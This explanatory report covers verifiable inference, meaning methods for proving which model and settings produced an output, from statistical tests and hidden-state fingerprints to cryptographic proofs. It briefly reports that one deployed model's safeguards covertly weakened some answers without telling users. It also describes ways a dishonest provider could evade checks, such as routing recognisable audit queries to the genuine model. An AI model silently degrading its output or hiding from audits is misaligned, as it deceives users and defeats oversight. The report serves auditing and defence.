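# Verifiable inference: proving which AI model produced an output

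## What would a proof of the model behind an answer have to show?

Verifiable inference is a set of methods that let the operator of an AI model give evidence that a particular model, with particular settings, produced a particular output. Inference means running a trained model on a prompt to produce an output. Most people who use large language models send their prompts to a provider, which runs the model on its own hardware and returns the output. The provider usually labels the output with a model's name, but nothing in the text links that name to the computation that produced the output.

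In the simplest case, a customer pays for one model and the provider runs a cheaper one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for this among "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where they send the requests. They found 17 such services, which had been used in 187 academic papers. At three of the services, they tested 24 endpoints, the addresses that each serve one named model. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's replies with replies typical of known models. On the medical benchmark MedQA, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the shadow ones. Zhang and colleagues do not call this proof, because a fingerprint is probabilistic and an unstable service can also give bad answers.

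### What a provider could change

Swapping the whole model is the crudest option. The fullest catalogue comes from Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, and it includes the following:

- A smaller or older model, for every request or only when demand is high.
- Heavier quantization, which means storing or computing the model's numbers with fewer bits. A 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model needs about a quarter of the memory, and its results differ slightly.
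- Skipped work, such as omitting some of the model's layers, dropping earlier parts of a long conversation, or accepting a small model's guesses without having the large model check them.
- A different hidden prompt, the instructions that a provider places ahead of the user's text.
- Less reasoning, where the model would otherwise write long hidden working before its answer.
- A cached answer, generated earlier for the same or a similar request.

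Most of these save money, but that is not the only motive. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, point out that a provider could rewrite the hidden prompt to suit its commercial goals. A provider can also cheat on only some of its traffic. *CertClaim* (2026), a proposal for auditing coding agents, assumes a dishonest provider that makes substitutions in a fraction of sessions and adapts to the auditor.

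According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company's apps re-run certain flagged requests on a different model by default, show a notice, and label the reply with the model that answered. But when Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its safeguards weakened answers about cutting-edge AI development without telling users, on an estimated 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a 319-page document, and it made the safeguard visible after protests. These users had asked for Fable 5 and received answers labeled Fable 5, so proof of the model's name alone would not have revealed the weakening.

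The model an auditor tests may not be the model the public uses. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes "fairwashing", in which a provider answers the auditor with an unbiased model and everyone else with a biased one. The problem can also arise without deception. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) considers an auditor who certifies a model before release and later wants to know whether the public system is still the certified one. Its example is the regulatory proceedings of late 2025 over xAI's chatbot Grok, in which nobody could definitively distinguish the version that had produced harmful outputs from the version xAI deployed as the remedy. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) argues that audit evidence expires whenever the provider changes the model, so organisations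 should audit again after each change. They can do that only if they know the model has changed.

### What the text alone can settle

A single answer is almost no evidence of which model produced it. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one model can give many answers to the same prompt, and two models can give the same answer. A large collection of answers is better evidence.

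*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned this into a statistical test. The auditor takes 25 prompts, each asking for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage, and collects short completions from the suspect service and from a trusted copy of the model. The test compares completions position by position. The auditor concludes that the models differ if two completions from different sources agree less often than two from the same source, by more than chance would explain. At ten samples per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions. When one model was swapped for another, power was 100% for every pair except some within Meta's Llama family, where it fell to about 75%. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer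 2024, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 deviated from the weights Meta had released.

The test weakens quickly when the provider mixes honest and dishonest answers. Suppose it substitutes a cheap model in a fraction *q* of requests. The customer then sees the distribution

P_mixed = (1 − *q*) · P_claimed + *q* · P_cheap,

which differs from the claimed distribution by only *q* times the full difference between the two models. The statistic in this test is a squared distance, so it shrinks with *q*². At 20% substitution the signal is 4% of its full size, and the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many samples to recover it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured the effect with 8-bit copies of Llama models. At 20% substitution, power fell to about 0.05, which is the false-alarm rate and so no better than chance. For smaller models it was usually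 near 0.05 even when every answer came from the quantized copy. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantized version, and accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%.

Newer tests are much cheaper. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, rely on the stable biases models show when asked to pick a number, letter or colour "at random". Their audit asks five such questions 50 times each. They tried it on 240 pairings of 16 current models. For the four claimed models they studied in detail, it was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost $0.003 to $0.048 per audit. They could also estimate what share of requests went to a substitute model, but only in simulations where the substitution didn't depend on the content of the request. A real reseller could recognise a customer who asks for a random number 50 times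 and send those requests to the genuine model. Miao and colleagues leave that problem open. Changing a setting can also cause false alarms. Requiring answers in JSON, a structured data format, led the test to reject one DeepSeek model in at least 99% of trials, although the model was the same.

These tests are inexpensive enough to be worth running, but they only measure behaviour on the questions asked. A provider could still use a different model for other questions. Stronger evidence has to come from the computation that produced the answer.

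### How a model produces an answer

A language model consists of an architecture, which is the layout of the calculation, and weights, the numbers learned in training. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (128,256 entries in Llama 3). Each token becomes a list of numbers, and the model passes these lists through a stack of layers. Within a layer most of the work is multiplication and addition. In the simplified form that Anchuri and colleagues use, each new value is

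a_j = φ(Σ w_ij · a_i),

where the a_i are values from the previous layer, the w_ij are weights, and φ is a fixed non-linear function. Layers also let each token's list draw on those of earlier tokens. The intermediate list for a token is its hidden state; in Llama 3.1-8B it has 4,096 entries.

After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The provider's software then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling uses a pseudo-random number, generated from a starting value called the seed. If the probabilities are 0.7 for "Paris", 0.2 for "Lyon" and 0.1 for "Nice", a draw of 0.83 gives "Lyon" because it falls between 0.7 and 0.9. The software appends the chosen token to the text and the process repeats.

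The hardware can process all the prompt's tokens in one parallel pass, called prefill, because they are known at the start. It then generates new tokens one at a time, because each depends on the one before. This phase is called decode. The chip must fetch the weights from memory again for every decode step, and Ong and colleagues explain that moving this data limits the speed. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so generating a 1,000-token answer means moving about 16 terabytes, although a provider can use each pass to serve many users' requests.

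A verifier checking a finished answer avoids this delay because every token is already known. The verifier can feed the prompt and the answer through the model in a single prefill and obtain the hidden state and the probabilities at every position. This takes about the same amount of arithmetic as generating the answer, but without the thousand sequential steps. This method, called re-execution, would be a nearly complete solution for anyone who holds the weights if running the same model on the same input always gave the same numbers.

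### Why honest runs disagree

They do not, because computers round. Take a machine that keeps four significant digits and add 1000, 0.4 and 0.4 in two different orders:

- (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4: the first sum is 1000.4, which rounds to 1000. Adding 0.4 again gives 1000.
- 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4): the bracket gives 0.8, and 1000.8 rounds to 1001.

Both are correct by the machine's rules. The bf16 format common in language models is less precise than this, with between two and three significant decimal digits. Each hidden state depends on very many such sums.

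The order of addition varies partly because providers process several customers' requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the chip's software splits its sums differently depending on the batch's size. The numbers computed for one customer's request therefore depend on how many other requests are in the batch. The type of chip, the number of chips and the software version also affect the order.

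Usually the differences are too small to change the output. But when two candidate tokens are almost tied, a change in the last digit can reverse their order, and everything after that token may diverge. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that the same prompt can give different tokens alone and in a batch even under greedy decoding, which involves no randomness. Du (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that tokens can also differ between two 16-bit formats on identical hardware. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and compared the greedy outputs with their own runs of the same two models. The outputs never matched exactly. Calculating in 32 bits removes nearly all of the variation, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), but each number then takes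 up twice as much memory.

Comparing cryptographic hashes of a model's hidden states would routinely reject honest providers. In such a scheme, the provider would publish a hash of its hidden states, and a verifier would re-execute the model and compare. A cryptographic hash condenses any data to a short value, and changing one bit of the data gives a completely different value. For a 1,000-token answer from Llama 3.1-8B, the last layer alone holds about four million numbers, and one rounding difference among them would make the hashes disagree. A usable fingerprint of hidden states, such as TOPLOC, therefore has to tolerate small errors. This makes quantization hard to detect, because it also causes small errors.

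### What a commitment fixes

The weights do not have this problem. They are a fixed file, identical bit for bit each time the provider loads it, so an ordinary hash works. The provider can hash the weights together with a secret random number and publish the result as a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It cannot later pass off other weights as the committed ones, because it would have to find a second set with the same hash. The random number stops outsiders from testing guesses about the weights.

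A commitment does not tie a product name to one model. In August 2026 DeepSeek (2026) launched its official V4-Pro model and told API customers that the model names "remain unchanged". NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* page lists the same release as superseding a preview model. A customer who kept requesting V4-Pro would therefore have switched releases without changing any code. A commitment can link a deployed model to a safety-tested one only if the auditor recorded the tested model's commitment.

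A proof of the model behind an answer would have to show, roughly, that the weights under a given commitment produced this output from this prompt and any hidden instructions the provider has declared, under a stated sampling rule and within a stated numerical tolerance. Song commits to the hidden prompts, number formats and sampling rule along with the weights, and has the customer supply a fresh random value so that the provider cannot replay an old answer.

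No method provides all of this to everyone with little overhead. Four questions help compare the methods, and the black-box test by Miao and colleagues illustrates how to apply them.

1. What must the verifier hold? Here it is access to a reference endpoint. Re-execution needs the weights, and cryptographic proofs aim to remove that need.
2. Whom must the verifier trust? Here it is whoever runs the reference endpoint. With attestation, a chip's signed statement about the code loaded on it, it is the chip's maker.
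3. What does the evidence cover: the weights, the prompt, the sampling, or only some of these? The black-box test covers none of them directly, only their combined effect on five questions.
4. What does it cost, and who pays? The auditor pays less than five cents per audit and up to about a dollar to build the reference, and the provider does not have to cooperate at all.

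## How can someone who holds the weights check a provider's work?

A verifier who holds the weights can re-run the declared model on the finished text, but needs data from the provider's run to compare against. In TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the provider supplies a small fingerprint of the model's hidden states.

1. While generating the answer, the provider takes the last layer's hidden state once every 32 tokens and picks out its 128 largest values, ignoring plus and minus signs. It also does this once for the prompt.
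2. The provider encodes the positions and values of those 128 entries as a polynomial and sends its coefficients along with the answer.
3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the answer through the declared model in a single prefill pass and finds the 128 largest values in its own hidden states.
4. The verifier evaluates the provider's polynomial at its own 128 positions and compares the results with its own values.

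### The polynomial

Listing the positions and values directly would take 6 bytes per entry, or 768 bytes. The polynomial takes about a third of that because the verifier can work out the positions. Three points determine a polynomial with three coefficients, and 128 points determine one with 128. To avoid rounding, the scheme uses whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus.

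Suppose the modulus is 17, and the three largest values are 5, 9 and 2, at positions 1, 4 and 6. The polynomial through these points is

P(x) = 3x² + 9x + 10 (mod 17).

At position 4, the polynomial gives 48 + 36 + 10 = 94, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 17. A verifier who finds the same three positions gets back 5, 9 and 2. If the verifier's own run had put position 3 among the largest values, the polynomial would return 13 there. That number is unrelated to anything in the provider's hidden state, so the verifier would see a mismatch.

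The real scheme stores 128 coefficients and a modulus at 2 bytes each, for a total of 258 bytes per 32 tokens. Storing the full hidden states of Llama 3.1-8B for those tokens would take 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes.

### Why the largest values, and how close is close enough

Rounding causes the largest relative errors when two large numbers nearly cancel. The four-digit machine described earlier gave either 1000 or 1001 for the same sum. Adding 1000 to each gives 2000 and 2001, which differ by about 0.05%, but subtracting 1000 gives 0 and 1, which differ by 100% of the larger value. Small entries in a hidden state often result from such cancellations, while large entries usually do not.

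Ong and colleagues confirmed this on 2,000 prompts. They compared exponents, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size as a power of two. Among the 128 largest values, 99.5% of exponents matched exactly between generation and re-run, compared with 91.5% across all 4,096 values. Nearly all the largest errors were in the smaller half of the values.

The rest of a stored number is its mantissa, which gives the finer detail. In bf16 the mantissa has 7 bits, so it takes values from 0 to 127. The numbers 6.5 and 6.53125 have the same exponent, and their mantissas differ by one step. The verifier rejects a bf16 fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also compares the mantissas of the numbers whose exponents agree, and rejects the fingerprint if they differ by more than 10 steps on average or more than 8 at the median.

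### What the experiments covered

Ong and colleagues generated 512 tokens for each of 400 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, INTELLECT-1-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it. They ran and checked the models on every combination of three hardware setups, which were one Nvidia A100 data-centre chip, one RTX 4090 consumer card and two 4090s. They also mixed three implementations of attention (the part of a layer that draws on earlier tokens): Flash Attention 2, PyTorch's standard version and FlexAttention. Honest runs never produced more than 28 exponent mismatches.

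Dishonest runs fell far outside that range. When the provider secretly added the instruction "Always praise tacos" to the prompt, the verifier found at least 67 mismatches. Two longer hidden prompts gave at least 74 and 95, and a different model gave at least 125 out of 128.

Ong and colleagues describe this as 100% accuracy, with no false positives or negatives. The claim covers only the settings they tested, and they chose the thresholds after studying error statistics from the same experiments. The precision test was also an easy one, in which the verifier had to tell 16-bit from 32-bit computation. A provider that wants to save money today would more likely use 8 or 4 bits. In preliminary tests with fp8, an 8-bit format, the margin was small, and Ong and colleagues expect reliable detection only if the provider and verifier use the same hardware and attention software. They add that slight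 fine-tuning and minor prompt changes are much harder to detect, and that a user might search for prompts that make an honest provider fail the check.

### Right hidden states, wrong author

A provider can cheat with less compute by writing the whole answer with a small model, running the declared model once over the finished text, and taking the fingerprints from that run. This replaces the slow decode on the large model with a fast prefill. TOPLOC accepts the result because these really are the declared model's hidden states for that text, as Ong and colleagues acknowledge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider could fingerprint any text this way, even text that no model wrote. The verifier therefore also has to check how the provider chose the tokens.

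Prime Intellect, the company where most of TOPLOC's developers work, had to deal with this when it trained a 32-billion-parameter model using answers generated on volunteers' computers. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe two additional checks:

- The verifier looks at the probability the declared model gives to each token in the answer. If that model chose the tokens, most probabilities are close to 1. If a smaller model chose them, a second cluster appears near 0, made up of tokens the declared model would hardly ever pick.
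- The answer must either reach the maximum length or end with an end-of-text token to which the declared model gave a probability above 0.1. Otherwise a volunteer could save work by stopping early.

These checks are coarse. A quantized copy of the declared model makes nearly the same choices as the original, so it would probably not produce a second cluster.

*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) proposes a statistical version for Inference.net, a network of independently owned chips. The operator returns the logarithms of the 20 or so highest token probabilities at each step. The verifier recomputes them at ten random points in the answer and applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The verifier accepts the answer if the test's p-value is at least 0.95. This threshold works because an honest operator and the verifier compute nearly the same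 numbers, though it would be far too strict for two independent samples. With Llama-3.2-3B as the declared model, the p-values were above 0.999 for honest operators, about 0.15 for an fp8 copy and about 0.006 for a 1-billion-parameter substitute.

Singh says that LOGIC catches operators who switch to a cheap model for decoding, which is true if they report that model's probabilities. But an operator can instead run the declared model over the finished text and report its probabilities, so Karvonen and colleagues seem right to argue that LOGIC has the same gap as TOPLOC.

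### Fixing the random numbers

Karvonen and colleagues close the gap by making the provider's choice of tokens almost predictable. In their method, Token-DiFR, the provider and the verifier use the same seed, so the verifier can work out which token the declared model should have produced at each step.

Many inference programs sample by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total, a procedure called the Gumbel-max trick. In the earlier example, the probabilities are 0.7 for "Paris", 0.2 for "Lyon" and 0.1 for "Nice", and the scores are their logarithms, about −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. If the seed produces the random numbers 0.2, 1.9 and 0.5, the totals are −0.16, 0.29 and −1.80, and "Lyon" wins. Returning "Lyon" then gives the provider a divergence of 0 for this token, returning "Paris" gives 0.29 − (−0.16) = 0.45, and returning "Nice" gives 2.09.

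An honest provider's rounding differences change which token scores highest only when the top candidates are nearly tied, and the divergence is then small. *MarginGate* (2026) found that batching rarely changed a token in greedy decoding. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between an honest provider and the verifier. The verifier averages the divergence over many tokens and compares it with the average from known honest runs.

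They report accuracy as AUC, the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest batch scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The results below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models to check.

| What the provider changed | AUC at 300 tokens | AUC at 3,000 | AUC at 10,000 |
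|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit storage of earlier tokens' values (the KV cache) | 0.922 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Temperature (the randomness setting) of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.702 | 0.769 |

The 4-bit result is a large improvement on text-only tests, and 300 tokens is only a few paragraphs. The result is slightly weaker if the verifier tolerates at most 1% false alarms. The corresponding score is then 0.977 at 300 tokens, and it takes about 1,000 tokens to reach 1. The temperature change was hard to detect because the honest runs came from different types of chip, which widened the range of normal variation. When the provider and verifier used the same chips and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the temperature change.

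Karvonen and colleagues propose Activation-DiFR for checking the computation alone. The provider compresses each hidden state with a random projection, which multiplies it by a random matrix and roughly preserves distances. The method detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens and needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Because it does not check token choice, they recommend combining it with Token-DiFR in critical applications.

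Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so anyone can check a provider of an open-weight model without the provider's cooperation. Karvonen and colleagues did this in November 2025 with five public services for Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. An older prompt template probably explains much of the difference at Cerebras and DeepInfra, so a high divergence score does not show that a provider degraded the model. A low score does not prove that a provider is honest either, because it could serve the real model only for greedy requests. Checking ordinary traffic requires the seeds, and the ICML 2026 version of *DiFR* notes that a verifier who has them can check any logged request afterwards.

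### If honest runs matched exactly

All these thresholds exist because the results of honest runs differ. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that the differences come mostly from run conditions that could be recorded. Ordinary inference software on Nvidia chips gave bit-for-bit identical results when Cankaya fixed the chip model, the exact weights, the way the work is split across chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. The exception was software that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, which Cankaya found only in some routines for quantized weights.

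If the provider records those five things, checking becomes pass or fail. An ordinary cryptographic hash of one late hidden state would be enough to reveal any numerical change that affected that state. The verifier does not need the same chips, because a program can imitate their rounding on an ordinary processor. Cankaya wrote one that exactly reproduced intermediate values that four types of Nvidia chip computed for the small model Qwen3-4B. It does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most frontier models. Exact matching also makes the single prefill pass less convenient, because prefill and decode can round differently.

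Alternatively, the provider can run software whose results do not depend on the batch. *LLM-42* notes that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used inference programs, have adopted this approach. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for one early version, and says DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own. *MarginGate* repeats only the near-tied steps with deterministic software to save computation. These were 15% to 19% of steps in its tests on two models. The verifier still needs the sampling rule and the seed to check token choice.

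### Checking a sample

A verifier does not have to re-run everything. Suppose a provider substitutes a fraction *p* of its answers and the verifier checks *k* answers chosen at random. The probability of finding at least one substitution is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p* is 1% and *k* is 300, the probability that the verifier finds no misreported answers is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The total number of answers hardly matters, provided it is much larger than *k*. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of detecting a provider that misreports 0.1% of its work.

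The formula assumes that the provider hands over its fingerprints before it learns which answers the verifier will check, and that a check never misses a substitution. If each check catches only half of the substituted answers, 300 checks find one with a probability of 78%. Checks can also raise false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per check, an honest provider would face at least one in 300 checks with the same 95% probability, so a verifier should pool the evidence or repeat a failed check before punishing anyone. Sampling can detect frequent substitution, but 300 checks would almost certainly miss a provider that substituted one answer in a million.

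In INTELLECT-2, volunteers' machines did most of the computing and submitted files of answers with TOPLOC fingerprints. Trusted validators checked a random subset, typically within a minute. Producing the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%. Volunteers earned rewards for valid work, but a machine that sent a rejected file received a penalty and lost its place in the pool. Because some answers go unchecked, the penalty must exceed what a volunteer saves by substituting one answer. If validators check one answer in 100, cheating is unprofitable on average only if the penalty is more than 100 times that saving.

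Prime Intellect's next project, SYNTHETIC-2, used DeepSeek-R1 and other models to generate training data. The largest models did not fit on one volunteer's machine, so a group of machines split the layers. The whole group earned its reward if the final output passed; otherwise, the validators replayed the layers stage by stage to find the first faulty machine. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) reports that this second version of TOPLOC also checks token choice with reproducible random numbers, much as Token-DiFR does.

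The run produced four million answers on 1,253 chips in three days. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that a check typically took 25 times less computing than generating the answer again, and gives a false-positive rate of 0.000925%. That rate is 37 penalties divided by four million answers, so it counts every penalty as a mistake. If validators checked only some of the answers, the rate per check was higher. The run is good evidence that the method is practical at scale and rarely punishes honest volunteers. It is weak evidence about how many cheats the method catches, because the company gives no estimate of how many dishonest answers got through.

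### What the verifier has to hold

Re-running a large model also takes substantial hardware. *SVIP* (2024) avoids the re-run by training a small extra model to recognise the declared model's hidden states, and it relies on a secret that providers must not learn. According to Ong and colleagues, it rejects 4.4% of honest answers and accepts 3% of dishonest ones, and a provider could obtain the secret by signing up as a customer. In *TensorCommitments* (2026), by Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, the provider commits to its hidden states and proves selected parts of them. They report better detection of targeted tampering than earlier methods, but their verifier still receives the model.

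The main restriction on all the re-execution methods is that the verifier needs the weights. Karvonen and colleagues say that outsiders cannot use their method on a closed-weight model, although the company that owns the model can use it to monitor its own servers. The verifier also needs the full prompt, including any hidden instructions. Without those instructions, an honest provider fails the check, as the one with the taco instruction did. But an outside auditor who receives the full prompt can read the customer's conversation. To check token choice at ordinary settings, the verifier also needs the seed and the exact sampling procedure.

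## Can a cryptographic proof replace access to the weights?

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check a computation without repeating it. The verifier needs the provider's commitment, the text and the proof, but not the weights. In the two most developed systems, FlashProve and Sable, the provider needs roughly 40 to 95 times as much GPU time to produce a proof as to run the inference.

### How to build a proof

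The steps below follow Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. Solberg works at the company MoonMath.ai.

A plain hash fixes the weights, but the provider cannot use it to prove a fact about part of them. Sable's commitment therefore treats blocks of weights as the coefficients of polynomials and evaluates each polynomial at twice as many points as it has coefficients. Two different such polynomials agree at fewer than half of the points, so changing a single weight changes more than half of its polynomial's values. The provider then hashes the values together in a Merkle tree until one hash remains. Later, the provider can reveal any value along with the short chain of hashes that links it to that final hash. Sable's verifier checks 153 random positions this way.

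Proofs work with whole numbers, so the provider also has to convert the model to integers. For example, a weight of 0.37 rounds to 47 in units of 1/128, and an activation of 1.6 rounds to 51 in units of 1/32. Their product is 2,397 in units of 1/4,096, or about 0.585, compared with the exact answer of 0.592. This rounding makes the model somewhat less accurate, but adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, so running the model honestly always gives the same result.

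The proof uses remainders modulo a prime, so a provider could cheat by swapping numbers with the same remainder, such as 1 and 18 modulo 17. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and proves that the intermediate values stay small enough not to wrap around.

Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products. The sumcheck protocol proves such sums. Suppose part of a hidden state is (1, 2, 3, 5), the matching weights are (2, 1, 4, 3), and the provider claims that the products add up to 31.

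1. The provider draws straight lines from the first half of each list to the second half. In the hidden state, 1 and 3 give 1 + 2x, and 2 and 5 give 2 + 3x. The weights give 2 + 2x and 1 + 2x.
2. It multiplies the matching lines, adds the results and sends p(x) = (1 + 2x)(2 + 2x) + (2 + 3x)(1 + 2x) = 10x² + 13x + 4. The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 4 + 27 = 31.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 3. At x = 3 the lists shrink to (7, 11) and (8, 7), and the provider must now show that their products add up to p(3) = 133.
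4. The provider repeats the procedure and sends q(y) = (7 + 4y)(8 − y) = −4y² + 25y + 56. The verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = 56 + 77 = 133 and picks another random number, say 2.
5. Each list is now a single number, 15 for the hidden state and 6 for the weights. The verifier checks that 15 × 6 = q(2) = 90.

The verifier has not seen either list. It needs only the 15 and the 6, which the provider proves from its commitments. A provider that claimed 32 would have to send a different polynomial in step 2, such as 10x² + 14x + 4, and then prove 136 instead of 133. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, and Sable's verifier picks from about 2¹²⁴ numbers, so the provider would almost certainly still have a false claim to prove. Each round halves the lists, so lists of 4,096 entries take 12 rounds. A random combination of rows and columns reduces a whole matrix product to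 one sum of this kind.

Sumcheck handles addition and multiplication, but the softmax step in attention, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1, needs exponentials. Sable uses a fixed table of inputs and rounded outputs, and the provider proves that it took every result from the table. Suppose the table contains 3, 4 and 5, and the computation used 3, 5 and 5. The provider shows that

1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 5) = 1/(Z − 3) + 0/(Z − 4) + 2/(Z − 5)

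at a random Z. If the computation had used 6, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 6), and no choice of counts on the right could match it. In practice each entry is an input paired with its output, and a random multiplier merges the two into one number. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens contains about 108 billion of these lookups.

So far, the verifier has had to supply random numbers during the proof. The provider can instead compute each number as a hash of everything it has sent up to that point. It still has to fix its message before it knows the number, and anyone can check the finished proof later. However, the provider can privately try many messages, looking for a number that lets a false proof pass. Solberg puts the chance of success at 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, so even with 2⁶⁴ attempts the chance is at most 2⁻³⁹, about one in 550 billion.

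### Soundness without secrecy

These steps provide soundness, which means that a false claim passes only with a stated, very small probability. They do not keep the weights secret. In the example, the verifier learned that one particular mix of the four weights equals 6:

2·2 − 4·1 − 3·4 + 6·3 = 6.

Four equations like this, with different random numbers, would usually be enough to work out all four weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal every weight in the model, and therefore recommends Sable only for open-weight models. A verifier could also rerun an open-weight model, but a Sable proof gives an exact answer and can be checked on one ordinary processor core.

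A zero-knowledge proof adds random values that mask everything the verifier sees. zkLLM, published in 2024, combined this masking with sumcheck and lookups for models of up to 13 billion parameters. According to Solberg, zkLLM proved 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on an A100 chip, after a one-time commitment that took 986 seconds.

All the tokens of a finished reply are known, so a single proof can cover one pass over the whole text. For a 2,000-token reply, this takes about 13 minutes at zkLLM's speed. Ong and colleagues estimate 23 days, some 2,500 times longer, because they assume a separate proof for every token, at about 990 seconds each. That is close to the time zkLLM needs for its one-time commitment. The proof must also cover the choice of each token, but proving random sampling added no measurable time in Solberg's tests, which had 16 generated tokens.

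### FlashProve and Sable

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that hides the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists developers affiliated with StarkWare and Succinct, two companies that build proof systems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes the company calling the work "intermediate progress".

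The FlashProve figures below come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*; Razzaq (2026), *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*; and Solberg, who compares FlashProve with Sable.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token | Qwen2.5-32B: 32.5 billion parameters, all used |
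| Proving time on one chip | About 223 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens (H100) | 92.5 s for one sequence of 4,096 tokens (RTX PRO 6000) |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB per request | 141 MB |
| Time to check | 17 s on 24 processor threads, 21 s on one | 19 s on one core |
| Cost relative to ordinary 8-bit inference | 72 to 94 times | About 90 times |
| Output tokens checked | One by default | All, including sampling and where the reply stops |
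| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Same greedy token as the 16-bit model | 93.2% and 90.6% of positions, on two sets of text | 86.3% of positions |

Constantin reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second in batches of 24, or 17 a second for a single request, while the only earlier system to prove this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. The work depends mostly on the parameters each token uses, so a 400-billion-parameter model is feasible on one chip. The provider takes 39 minutes to produce a commitment, which customers download once as a 6.5 MB file.

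But the figure of 110 tokens a second includes the prompt. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only that one token is the model's greedy choice after a given text of up to 1,024 tokens. It does not show that the model wrote the earlier part of the reply. A batch of 24 proofs takes 223 seconds, so FlashProve checks about one chosen token every nine seconds. According to Solberg, an optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than greedy choice. FlashProve also does not check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short.

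One commitment keeps the weights secret for only about 16 million requests, so a service that proved a million replies a day would need a new one every 16 days. Each time, it would have to convince customers that the new commitment was to the same weights.

Claude, Anthropic's model, helped build FlashProve. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. These proofs also cover a slow reference verifier. Pogorelec reports that the fast verifier for everyday use agreed with the reference verifier on every test proof, but the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The software that produces proofs has not been formally verified. A bug there could leak the weights, because secrecy depends on the provider's software following the protocol. A correct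 verifier would still reject false claims, because soundness holds however the provider behaves.

Sable covers more of what a customer would want to know. It proves every generated token, the stopping rule and the sampling, with a seed that depends on a random value from the customer. It can also handle 16,384 tokens at once. Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents. In exchange for this coverage, the proof is larger and provides no secrecy. The customer must also have the full text, including any hidden instructions.

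*Maverick* (2026), a separate scheme that shares its name with the Llama model, doesn't require the server to do any work beyond running the model. The customer's computer checks the model's matrix products. In the version for customers with a graphics chip, the customer's computer also stores and runs part of the model, so the provider has to share those weights.

### The proved model and the served model

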